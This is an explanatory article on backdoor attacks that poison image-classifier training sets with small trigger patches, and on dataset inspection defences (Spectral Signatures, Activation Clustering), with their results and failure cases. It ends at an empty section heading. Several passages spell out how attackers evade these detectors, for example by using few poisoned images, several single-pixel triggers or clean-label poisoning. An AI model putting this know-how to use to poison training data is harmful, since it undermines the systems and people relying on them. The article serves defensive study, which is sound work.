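# Detecting small-patch backdoors in image training datasets

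## How a small patch in a training set creates a backdoor

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from a training set of thousands or millions of labeled images. In a backdoor attack, someone adds poisoned images to the training set, which all show a chosen pattern called the trigger. From these images, the network learns to assign any picture with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. This learned rule is the backdoor. The network still classifies other pictures as usual. Some triggers are patterns blended faintly over the whole picture, or slight warps that a viewer would hardly notice. The simplest kind is a small patch of pixels.

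Attackers can get altered pictures into a training set because the people who train classifiers rarely take the pictures themselves. Many public datasets rely on volunteers or on automatic downloads from the internet (Gao, Doan and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, 2020), where anyone can post a picture.

### Stop signs with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the standard example in *BadNets*. They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They pasted a trigger, a mark about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign in copies of stop-sign images. Depending on the version, the mark was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. They labelled these copies as speed-limit signs, added them to the training set and trained the network. Stop signs are the source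 class, meaning the true class of the images the attacker puts the trigger on, and speed-limit signs are the target class.

| Result (%) | No backdoor | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the mark that the network calls speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| Accuracy on clean images, average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
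| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Accuracy on clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |

The first row gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The yellow-square network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

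The trigger can be far smaller than a sticker. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another, and in each case it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of triggered images.

### Why the network learns the patch

Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. A poisoned stop sign and an ordinary one carry different labels but look alike except for the sticker, so only the sticker can account for the difference. Training therefore leads the network to use the sticker, since nothing in the process marks stickers as irrelevant to a sign's meaning.

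Researchers call this kind of feature a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the label means. Shortcuts also arise by accident, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a backdoor trigger as a shortcut that somebody planted on purpose. Networks trained in the usual way seem to favour shortcuts. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) draws on earlier work on "simplicity bias", the tendency of networks to learn the simplest predictive feature (a colour, a texture, a trigger) before complicated ones such as an object's shape.

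If the patch is easy to learn, the network should learn it early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested this on nine attacks, including BadNets, by tracking the training loss, which falls as the network's answers approach the labels. In the first few passes through the data, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, but in some BadNets runs the network learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones and still ended up with a high attack success rate. BadNets is the small-patch attack, so learning speed looks like an unreliable way to identify images poisoned with small patches. The shortcut explanation still holds, since the network did eventually learn the patch, but a simple pattern isn't always learned first.

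### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

Developers normally test a classifier on images kept out of training. Those images do not carry the trigger, so they do not activate the backdoor, and the classifier's accuracy looks normal. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 250 poisoned images in the training set, the networks gave the attacker's answer on about 90% of triggered test images. They also scored 92–93% on the ordinary test set, the same as networks trained on clean data.

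In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) deleted images at random from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, which left much of the poison in place, and retrained networks on the remaining images. These networks had an average attack success rate of 93.56% and an average accuracy of 94.58%, compared with 94.97% accuracy for a network trained on the clean original.

The street-sign table shows some damage. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%, but most of that drop doesn't show in the average. A careful developer who checked each class might wonder about the 76.3%, but would not have the result from an unpoisoned dataset to compare it with, and some classes are normally harder than others.

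### What the attacker and the defender can do

Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was the outside firm that trained the network, and in some of the digit experiments they had to change the training settings to make the attack work. Looking for poisoned images doesn't help against that attacker, who never hands over the poisoned data. The threat model (what each side knows and can do) for dataset inspection assumes a weaker attacker, who can alter some of the images, and perhaps their labels, but cannot touch the training process or the finished model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues set out this version in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), with malicious data curators, crowdsourcing workers and compromised data sources in mind. Tran and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows which network the victim will train and how.

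The defender has the whole dataset and controls the training, so they can train a model on the suspect data, study the model and discard it. In the version of this setting that Yang and colleagues use, the defender does not know the trigger, the target class or how many images are poisoned, or even whether any are.

Detectors differ in what else they require. Chen and colleagues' method needs no trusted images. Yang and colleagues' method needs a small set of clean reference images that the defender has checked, by default 30 per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10. *SAGE* (2026) assumes a few examples already verified as poisoned, which is a much stronger requirement because a defender who can supply them has already found some of the poisoned images.

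Inspecting a dataset differs from inspecting a finished model or checking single inputs while the model is running. Someone who buys or downloads a network may never see the training images. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) addresses this case and tries to determine, from the model alone, whether it has a backdoor and which class the backdoor affects. At run time, the defender has to judge each incoming image, often quickly. The detector in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) does this using only the ability to send images to the model and read its outputs.

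Dataset inspection has to identify which training images are poisoned. The defender can spend hours on this, then delete the flagged images and train a new model on the rest. This usually requires at least one extra training run.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% proposed methods for use after training, while less than 5% proposed either methods for use before training or hybrids of several stages. These figures somewhat understate the work on datasets. The review classes the method of Tran and colleagues as a defence applied during training, presumably because it involves training a model, although its purpose is to find and remove poisoned images.

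### Wrong labels, right labels and poisoning rates

The street-sign attack is dirty-label poisoning, meaning that the poisoned images have wrong labels. Anyone who opened one would see a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) regard this as a real weakness of the attack, though they acknowledge that wrong labels can go unnoticed if there are very few.

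In clean-label poisoning, every label still matches its image. The attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, so in the street-sign example the stickers would go on real speed-limit signs. A person checking labels finds nothing wrong. However, the backdoor is harder to implant, because the network can learn to predict the label from the sign itself without relying on the sticker. Some attackers therefore also distort the picture slightly to make its natural features less useful for predicting the label.

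*NT-ML* (2025) reports that clean-label attacks generally succeed less often than attacks with wrong labels, and the experiments of Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. Four clean-label attacks met their target of a success rate above 80% on CIFAR-10, but three of the four missed it on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes.

The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned images in either the whole dataset or the target class, and the two figures can differ widely. The CIFAR-10 training set holds 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the dataset poisons 500 images. In a dirty-label attack, all 500 join the 5,000 genuine images of one class and make up 9.1% of the enlarged class. In a clean-label attack, the 500 are among the class's original 5,000, so the rate within the class is 10%. The 250 poisoned images in the experiment by Tran and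 colleagues are 0.5% of the dataset, or 5% when measured against the size of a class.

According to Abad and colleagues, defence papers most often use poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. They also note that the size of the target class limits the poisoning rate of a clean-label attack. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of equal size, so poisoning every image in the target class would affect only 1% of the dataset.

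A 3-by-3 patch covers only nine of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image (0.9%). At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker changes those nine pixels in one of every 100 training images.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, which can be low even when the other two rates look excellent. For example, if a detector catches all 500 of the poisoned images above and has a false positive rate of 2%, it also flags 990 of the 49,500 clean images. Only 500 of the 1,490 flagged images are poisoned, so its precision is about 34%.

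If a detector wrongly flags 2% of the clean images, a defender who deletes everything flagged loses that data, which may be tolerable. The false alarms are a bigger problem for someone who wants to look at each flagged image or accuse the person who supplied it. A detector may also miss enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor anyway, so researchers retrain on the cleaned dataset and measure the attack success rate again.

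### Feature vectors and the throwaway model

Poisoned images are hard to find by comparing pixels, because the patch is small relative to the ordinary differences between photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in total, and the 3 by 3 patch covers 27 of them. Two ordinary photographs of birds differ in nearly all 3,072, because the bird, the light and the background differ. When Tran and colleagues ran their own test directly on the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

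A trained network provides another description of the same image. It processes the image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that a chosen layer produces for an image is the image's feature vector, also called its activations or its representation. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers represent features that help tell the classes apart. In a bird classifier, one of these might be something like "has a beak", though individual numbers seldom have such clear meanings. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues, the layer before the final answer produces 512 numbers per image.

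If the network has learned a backdoor, its later layers will respond strongly to the trigger because it is useful for classification. Gu and colleagues saw this in their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the picture for local patterns) became active only when the trigger was present. Chen and colleagues explain that the network gives a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label for different reasons. It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in one image, and the features of a stop sign together with the sticker in the other. The two images should therefore have different feature vectors.

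Most detectors begin by training a model on the suspect data, because training amplifies a signal that is faint in the pixels. The resulting model may well contain the backdoor. Many detectors then look for an unusual group among the feature vectors of each class, while others identify which region of the image drives the model's prediction.

Detection that relies on the throwaway model could fail if that model happened not to learn the trigger. Its feature vectors would then hold little trace of the poisoned images, but a different network trained later on the same data might still learn the trigger. The main comparison by Yang and colleagues does not cover this case because it included only attacks that had succeeded more than 80% of the time.

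## Spectral Signatures: looking for an unusual direction in the features

A poisoned target class contains two groups of images, clean and poisoned. If the network has learned the backdoor, the groups have different average feature vectors, and this difference spreads the class out along the line between the two averages. Spectral Signatures, by Tran and colleagues, uses this spread to detect poisoned images. For each class, it finds the direction in which the feature vectors vary most and removes the images that lie farthest out along it. The method works only if that direction separates the poisoned images from the clean ones.

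### The algorithm step by step

The defender first chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, because the algorithm does not estimate that number. The remaining steps are as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, with the labels as they are.
2. Run every training image through the network, record its feature vector at a chosen late layer, and sort the vectors by label.
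3. Within each class, compute the average feature vector and subtract it from every vector, so that the class is centred on zero.
4. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix with one row per image and compute its top right singular vector, v. Of all directions through the centre, v is the one along which the squared distances of the images add up to the most.
5. Give each image the score ((feature vector − class average) · v)². The product inside the outer brackets is the image's projection, meaning how far it lies from the centre along v. Squaring treats both ends of the line alike, because the poisoned images could be at either end.
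6. Delete the highest-scoring images in each class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned images.
7. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The defender does not know which class is the target, so step 6 deletes images from every class. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 250, the algorithm deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned images, the other 3,500 are clean, giving a false positive rate of 7% and a precision of just under 7%. It would delete just as many images from a clean dataset. Spectral Signatures therefore ranks images but does not determine whether anyone has tampered with the dataset, so it would be a poor basis for accusing a supplier.

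Cleaning data with Spectral Signatures seems to have little effect on accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10. The networks that Tran and colleagues retrained scored between 92.2% and 93.0% on ordinary test images, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data.

### Why the pixels are not enough

Tran and colleagues also ran the procedure on the images themselves, using each image's 3,072 colour values in place of a feature vector, and could not detect the poison. They still could not detect it after switching off data augmentation, the random flips and shifts that developers apply to training images, which would otherwise have moved the trigger around.

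A one-pixel trigger adds far less variance to the raw pixel values than differences in brightness can. If an image's 3,072 colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, the trigger changes three of them, so it can move the image by at most √3, or about 1.7. If 5% of the class carries the trigger, it adds at most 0.14 to the variance of the class in that direction (the variance is the average squared distance from the average). If the images instead differed only in brightness, with all colour values rising and falling together with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance along that direction would be 3,072 × 0.1², or about 31.

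Training changes these proportions by amplifying the trigger's signal. A theoretical paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), finds a similar effect in a simplified setting where a single artificial neuron is trained on random data. When the neuron can learn its own feature, the poisoned data makes it learn to detect the trigger. An attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the data to a sixteenth of its original value then needs a trigger only twice as strong to get the same result, compared with four times as strong without feature learning. The paper analyzes the attack and does not test any detection method, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

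Whether poisoned images stand out in the learned features depends on the measure. Tran and colleagues compared several scores on a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. Projections onto the top singular vector separated the two groups, but projections onto a random direction did not, and the lengths of the feature vectors overlapped substantially.

### How far apart the two groups have to be

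Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the top direction is bound to separate the groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within either group, in any direction. Their lemma guarantees separation if

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The two groups are separated if some cut-off on the projections has less than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images below it. The required distance between the averages grows from about 11σ at 5% poison to about 24.5σ at 1%, because fewer poisoned images contribute to the stretching.

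The proof starts from how variance behaves in a mixture. Along any direction, the variance of the whole class is the weighted average of the variances inside the two groups, plus a term for the distance between their averages. Along the line joining the averages, that extra term is

ε(1 − ε) × (distance between the averages)².

By definition, the top direction v has at least as much variance as any other direction, so its variance is at least this large. Variation within the groups contributes at most σ² of it. Under the lemma's condition σ² is small by comparison, so most of the variance along v must come from the distance between the groups, and v must point largely along the line between them. At least two thirds of the squared distance between the groups' averages remains when the images are projected onto v, so the projected averages are at least 2σ/√ε apart.

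Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its average. Here, it means that at most a share ε of either group can lie more than σ/√ε from that group's own average along v. When ε is small, the class average, which the algorithm measures distances from, is close to the clean average, so the images far from the class average are mostly poisoned.

With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, the guarantee would still allow about a dozen poisoned images to fall below the cut-off and roughly 250 clean ones to lie above it. It also holds only for idealised distributions. The version for a finite dataset replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires on the order of d log n/ε images in the class, where d is the length of the feature vector and n is the number of images. When *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) re-created the CIFAR-10 experiments, the feature vectors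 had 4,096 numbers and each class had about 5,000 images. At 5% poison, the formula would require several hundred thousand images, up to a constant that the lemma does not specify.

Still, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It has to work for even the worst distributions that Chebyshev's inequality allows, and it compares the distance between the groups with the widest variation in any direction, even if the variation that matters is much narrower. Measurements by Tran and colleagues suggest how much stricter the condition is than it needs to be. In one experiment, they added images of planes with a trigger, labelled as birds, which moved the average feature vector of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 of these images, which fits the other measurements, the clean and poisoned averages would have been about 68 apart. The clean birds had a standard deviation (σ) of about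 17 in their widest direction, so the distance would have been about 4σ, half of what the lemma requires at that poisoning rate.

The poison still showed clearly in the singular values, which measure the spread along each main direction. For the clean birds, the three largest were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With the planes added, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The second and third of these are close to the two largest values for the clean birds, so the planes had in effect added a new direction with the largest spread. Cars labelled as cats produced the same pattern.

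### A toy case

An example with only two feature directions can show how the method succeeds and fails. Suppose the clean images in a class have variance 1 along an ordinary direction, such as the angle of the picture, and variance 0.5 along the direction in which the trigger moves an image. The poisoned images have the same variances, but their average is 6 units away along the trigger direction. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, the variance of the whole class along that direction is 0.5 + 36ε(1 − ε).

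| Poisoned share of the class | Variance, ordinary direction | Variance, trigger direction | Top direction | Distance from class average along the trigger direction: clean average / poisoned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.86 | Ordinary | 0.06 / 5.94 |
| 5% | 1 | 2.21 | Trigger | 0.3 / 5.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 9.5 | Trigger | 3 / 3 |

At 5% the method works very well, although a gap of 6 is well short of the 11 that the lemma requires. The features now spread most along the trigger direction, with the poisoned images far out and the clean ones near the centre.

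At a poisoned share of 1%, the method measures the wrong direction. The features now vary most with the angle of the picture, and the poisoned images are no more unusual in angle than the clean ones. The algorithm therefore deletes clean pictures taken from odd angles and removes poisoned ones only by chance. The two groups are as far apart as before, by more than eight standard deviations, but only along a direction the algorithm doesn't use. The switch happens abruptly at a poisoned share of about 1.4%. Just below that point, the poisoned images' scores drop from the highest in the class to unremarkable.

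In the last row, half the class is poisoned and the method fails for a different reason. The features vary by far the most along the trigger direction, so the algorithm finds it. But the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned images. Both groups are equally far from it, so the squared score doesn't separate them.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

In their main experiments, Tran and colleagues used a single pixel, a small X or a small L as the trigger. Apart from a few hand-made examples, they chose the shape, colour and position at random. For each of several pairs of source and target classes, they added 250 or 500 wrongly labelled images to the target class, or 5% or 10% of its 5,000 genuine images. They trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and took the feature vectors from one of its last layers. Other late layers also worked, but the method detected the most poison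 on average with this one.

Spectral Signatures reports 36 runs, covering 18 triggers at both poisoning rates. The algorithm left ten or fewer poisoned images in the dataset in 33 of them, and none in 20. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points above the rate for a network trained on clean data. The comparison is needed because a clean network sometimes assigns triggered images to the target class by mistake. For one trigger with cats as the target class, it did so on 8% of the triggered images.

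The three exceptions all started with 250 poisoned images, of which 57, 24 and 14 remained. The 18 runs with 250 poisoned images show a pattern when sorted by how well the network had learned the backdoor.

| Attack success rate before cleaning | Runs | Poisoned images left, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 1 | 57 |
| 83.3% | 1 | 24 |
| 87.8% to 89.8% | 4 | 1, 7, 10 and 14 |
| Above 95% | 12 | 0 or 1 |

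The detector missed the most poisoned images when the network had learned the backdoor weakly. This is probably because a network that responds weakly to the trigger moves the poisoned images only a short way in feature space, so they add less variance. The two worst runs appear to have used a single-pixel trigger, since Tran and colleagues mention that 250 poisoned images were too few for the network to learn such triggers properly. They repeated the experiment on VGG, an older network design, with 500 poisoned images per run. The most poison again remained in the two runs with the lowest attack success rates, with 23 images left at a rate of 83.5% and 12 at 82.9%.

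Weak learning also limits the damage. In the run that left 57 poisoned images, the retrained network gave the attacker's answer on 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a clean network, so 57 images were too few to implant that particular trigger. A defender would have little to worry about if weak learning were the only reason for missed poison.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class could hide the poisoned images. They merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets" and added cars with triggers to it. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. They also tried the reverse, with poisoned pets labelled as cars, and at most six poisoned images remained. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Features that distinguish cats from dogs do little to help a network predict the merged label, so its feature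 vectors may vary less than the images do.

A more basic difficulty is that a direction in which the features vary widely need not come from an attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without some assumption about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a rare but ordinary feature. To demonstrate this, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats, and networks trained on those pictures leaned towards "cat" whenever an image contained a hat. A dataset might also contain cats in hats without anyone having tampered with it. Spectral Signatures assumes that poisoned images separate from clean ones in feature space, and if a natural subgroup separates more strongly, the algorithm will delete that subgroup instead.

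### Too few poisoned images

Hayase and colleagues tested the method again on CIFAR-10, using only single-pixel triggers. They poisoned the data with trucks labelled as deer and trained a network modelled on that of Tran and colleagues. They gave the algorithm the target class, and it removed 1.5 times as many images from that class as had been poisoned.

| Poisoned images added | Attack success rate, no cleaning | Poisoned images removed | Attack success rate after cleaning and retraining |
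|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% |

The method works with 500 poisoned images, but it finds fewer than half of them when there are 250 and none when there are 125. In the last two rows, the attack became more successful after cleaning. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clean images, though some of the rise may be chance variation between training runs.

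They also attribute the failures to the problem shown in the toy case. When clean images vary much more in some directions than in others, the top direction of the class can reflect ordinary variation, while clean and poisoned images differ along a direction with less variation. They found that this is common in real feature vectors. Their detector, SPECTRE, therefore first estimates how clean images vary and evens out that variation.

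The results with 250 poisoned images are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores of Tran and colleagues. The trigger probably explains part of the difference, since the single pixel seems to have been the hardest of their three shapes for the defense. The choice of classes also matters. Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes. With 500 poisoned images, cleaning brought the attack success rate below 5% for three pairs and left it between 36% and 99% for the other six. With 125 poisoned images, cleaning worked for only one pair.

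These runs also show that the method can miss a backdoor that the network has learned well. With deer and cars as the two classes, 125 poisoned images produced an attack success rate of 95.1%, and the algorithm removed none of them. It also missed clean-label poisoning, for which Hayase and colleagues stamped a 3-by-3 patch in each corner of slightly distorted pictures from the target class. The algorithm removed all 250 poisoned images when there were 250, one when there were 125, and none when there were 62. Without cleaning, those 62 images, about 0.1% of the dataset, gave an attack success rate of 85.6%. A low poisoning rate is more dangerous than weak learning, because an attacker who finds a trigger that works with few images gets a strong backdoor with a faint signature.

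An attacker can also weaken the signature without using fewer images. Hayase and colleagues divided 500 poisoned images into groups, stamped a different single pixel on each group, and put all the pixels on each test image. This spreads the added variance over several directions, so each stands out less. The algorithm removed 172 of the 500 poisoned images with two groups and 147 with three. After retraining, the attack success rates were still 91.4% and 97.0%. To avoid detection, it seems to be enough to make the signature weaker than the ordinary variation within the class, although Tran and colleagues had suggested that an attack would have to stop the signature from arising at all.

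### Too many poisoned images

A dirty-label attack needs to poison only 10% of CIFAR-10 to produce the half-poisoned class in the toy case, because that puts 5,000 poisoned images alongside the 5,000 genuine members of the target class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested this attack with a 3-by-3 patch and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUROC of Spectral Signatures fell from 0.934 when 1% of the dataset was poisoned to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%, where the attack success rate was 97.2%.

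Part of this decline comes from how Tamang computed the score. Each image's score is its rank within its class, so when poisoned images make up a third or a half of a class, they cannot all score near the top. Even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.96 at 1% poisoning, 0.85 at 5% and 0.78 at 10%. The results at 1% and 5% are close to these limits. Only the result at 10% falls far below its limit, as one would expect if clean and poisoned images were about equally far from the class average.

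Khaddaj and colleagues, who include Spectral Signatures co-inventor Mądry, also found that the method did badly when a large share of the dataset was poisoned. They measured how often a retrained network classified triggered images correctly. A network without a backdoor should do so about 86% of the time. In two dirty-label attacks that poisoned 1.5% of the dataset, cleaning with Spectral Signatures raised this figure from 20% to 31% in one and from 50% to 78% in the other. In two attacks that poisoned 5%, it stayed below 14%.

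## Activation Clustering: splitting each class into two groups

Spectral Signatures deletes the same number of images from every class, poisoned or not. Activation Clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in the same year, decides separately for each class whether to remove any images. It splits the class's feature vectors into two groups and checks whether one of them looks poisoned. If neither does, the whole class stays in the dataset.

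The method relies on clean and poisoned images having different feature vectors, because different things in the images lead the network to the same label. When Chen and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of poisoned classes in three dimensions, the clean and poisoned images formed two visibly separate clouds. An unpoisoned class from a set of film reviews they also tested formed only one cloud.

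### From feature vectors to two groups

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training image through the network, record its feature vector at the last hidden layer (the last one before the output), and group the vectors by label.
3. Reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of statistically independent parts.
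4. Within each class, divide the shortened vectors into two groups with k-means.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned, and remove or relabel it if so.

The third step reduces the number of dimensions because distances become less informative as vectors get longer, with near and far points appearing almost equally far away. Chen and colleagues got roughly the same results with six and fourteen dimensions as with ten. They also found that the last hidden layer alone worked better on handwritten digits than a combination of layers, probably because early layers hold little information about the poison.

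K-means starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between images and their centres. Chen and colleagues tried several other clustering methods, but k-means gave them the best combination of speed and accuracy.

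### Three ways to judge the groups

K-means with two centres always returns two groups, even for a clean class. The method therefore needs a rule for step 5, and Chen and colleagues propose three.

**Relative size** is the check that takes the least computation. The Activation Clustering paper found that clean classes tend to split into two groups of similar size, while a class with 15% poison splits about 85% to 15%. The defender picks the largest poisoned share that seems plausible and flags any group smaller than that.

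**The silhouette score** measures how well two groups fit the data. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group and b its average distance to the images in the other group. The image's silhouette is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b).

An image with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means the image could almost as well belong to the other group. The class's score is the average over its images. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or one based on trusted data if the defender has any. If the class's score is above the threshold, the defender treats the smaller group as poisoned, assuming the attacker cannot have poisoned more than half the class.

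**Exclusionary reclassification** checks whether the images in a group match their label. The defender removes the group, trains a new network on everything else and uses it to classify the removed images. Let l be the number of images that the network assigns to their labeled class, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is above a threshold, by default 1, the defender treats the group as legitimate. If l/p is below the threshold, the defender treats the group as poisoned, and the other class is probably the source class.

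This works because a network trained without the poisoned group never learns to connect the trigger with the target class, so it classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign. If the defender removes half of a clean class, the network can still learn the class from the other half, and it gives most of the removed images their original label.

Chen and colleagues recommend exclusionary reclassification over the other two rules, but it takes the most compute, because testing both groups in each of ten classes separately requires 20 extra training runs. It also tests each group as a whole, so it cannot correct a bad split. If k-means puts half the poisoned images in each group, the new network still learns the backdoor from the half that remains and gives the removed half the attacker's label, so the removed images pass the test. Clean-label poisoning should also pass, since the target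 class is the correct label for those images.

### The digit zero, poisoned and clean

In their digit experiments, Chen and colleagues stamped a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom-right corner of each poisoned image and labelled the image as the next digit up, with nines labelled as zeros. These mislabelled nines made up 15% of the zero class.

| Measurement for the class "zero" | Poisoned | Clean |
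|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the two groups | 85% and 15% | 53% and 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Removed images that get their own label back | 1% | 96% |
| Removed images classified as nines | 90% | – |
| l/p | 0.01 | 15.18 |

All three rules give the right answer here. The smaller group in the poisoned class holds 15% of the images, so any size limit above 15% would flag it, while the clean class splits almost evenly. The two classes' silhouette scores fall on opposite sides of the suggested range. In the poisoned class, l/p is 1/90, or about 0.01, and the new network classifies the removed "zeros" as nines. The figures for the clean class are slightly inconsistent, because the ratio should be at least 24 if the network gives 96% of the images their own label, but the ratio is far above 1 either way.

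The two rules that need less compute have much less room for error in other classes. Chen and colleagues report that a clean class of fours split 70/30 and a poisoned class of warning signs split 71/29, so a size limit would have to lie between 29% and 30% to flag the poisoned class but not the clean one. The warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09 with or without poison. A poisoned class of twos scored 0.10, at the bottom of the suggested range.

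Software packages combine these rules differently. TrojanVision's *training_filtering* documentation describes a version that first requires a silhouette score above 0.1 and then flags groups smaller than 35% of the class. Applied to the nine image classes that Chen and colleagues measured, these defaults would detect seven of the poisoned versions and miss the poisoned warning-sign class, while the result for the poisoned twos would depend on rounding. They would also flag one clean class, a merged class of sevens, eights and nines that scored 0.11 and split 70/30. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module, which contains Chen and colleagues' own implementation, offers a rule that treats the smaller group as poisoned. Without a further check, that rule would flag part of every class in a clean dataset.

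A defender can also look at the groups. When Chen and colleagues averaged each group's images, the average of the poisoned images labelled zero was recognisably a nine. A mosaic of the suspicious speed-limit group showed stop signs with Post-it notes. Checking a group this way takes a person a few seconds, much less work than checking thousands of images one by one.

Once the source class is known, the defender can relabel the poisoned images instead of deleting them, and continue training the same network. For a digit-recognition network trained on 33% poisoned data, this took 14 passes through the relabelled images, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. The error rate on clean and poisoned images combined fell from 31–35%, depending on the class, to at most 1.6%.

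### Tests on digits and traffic signs

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the two groups matched the true division into clean and poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. A detector that flagged nothing would have 90% accuracy at this rate, so Chen and colleagues also report an F1 score of 99.96%. The F1 score is high only when precision and the true positive rate are both high. Results were nearly identical at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%.

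Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 15.8%. Splitting each class in half at random would give about 50% and 17%, so on average the pixel groups were almost unrelated to the poison. Some classes did worse than random. For the sevens, accuracy was 46.9% and the F1 score was 0.06%, which implies that the flagged group contained about two fifths of the class and hardly any of the poison. K-means had evidently split the class by some other difference, perhaps in how people write the digit.

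When Chen and colleagues raised the share of poisoned images to 33%, pixel clustering improved to 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%. The additional poisoned images were enough to change where k-means divided the class, even though the trigger was no easier to see in any single image.

On traffic signs, clustering the feature vectors scored 100% on both measures at poison rates of 15% and 33%. Chen and colleagues could not implant this backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so they could not test detection at those rates.

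They also tested whether k-means would still work when a class contained natural sub-groups. They merged sevens, eights and nines into one class, then poisoned it with sixes in one run and with fours, fives and sixes in another. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in both runs. They also added poisoned stop signs and speed-limit signs to the warning-sign class, which includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, and accuracy was 100%.

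Their explanation is that a network has to separate the source class from the target class, so the activations of a poisoned six keep many of the features of a six and remain distinct from those of the merged class. Training doesn't require the network to separate sevens from eights once they share a label. This explanation is convincing for dirty-label poisoning, but it doesn't apply to clean-label poisoning, which has no separate source class.

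All these poisoning rates are high. The lowest in any of the image tests was 10% of a class, whereas Hayase and colleagues reached a 95.1% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with 125 poisoned images, about 2.4% of the class containing them.

### Why a small poisoned group can get lost

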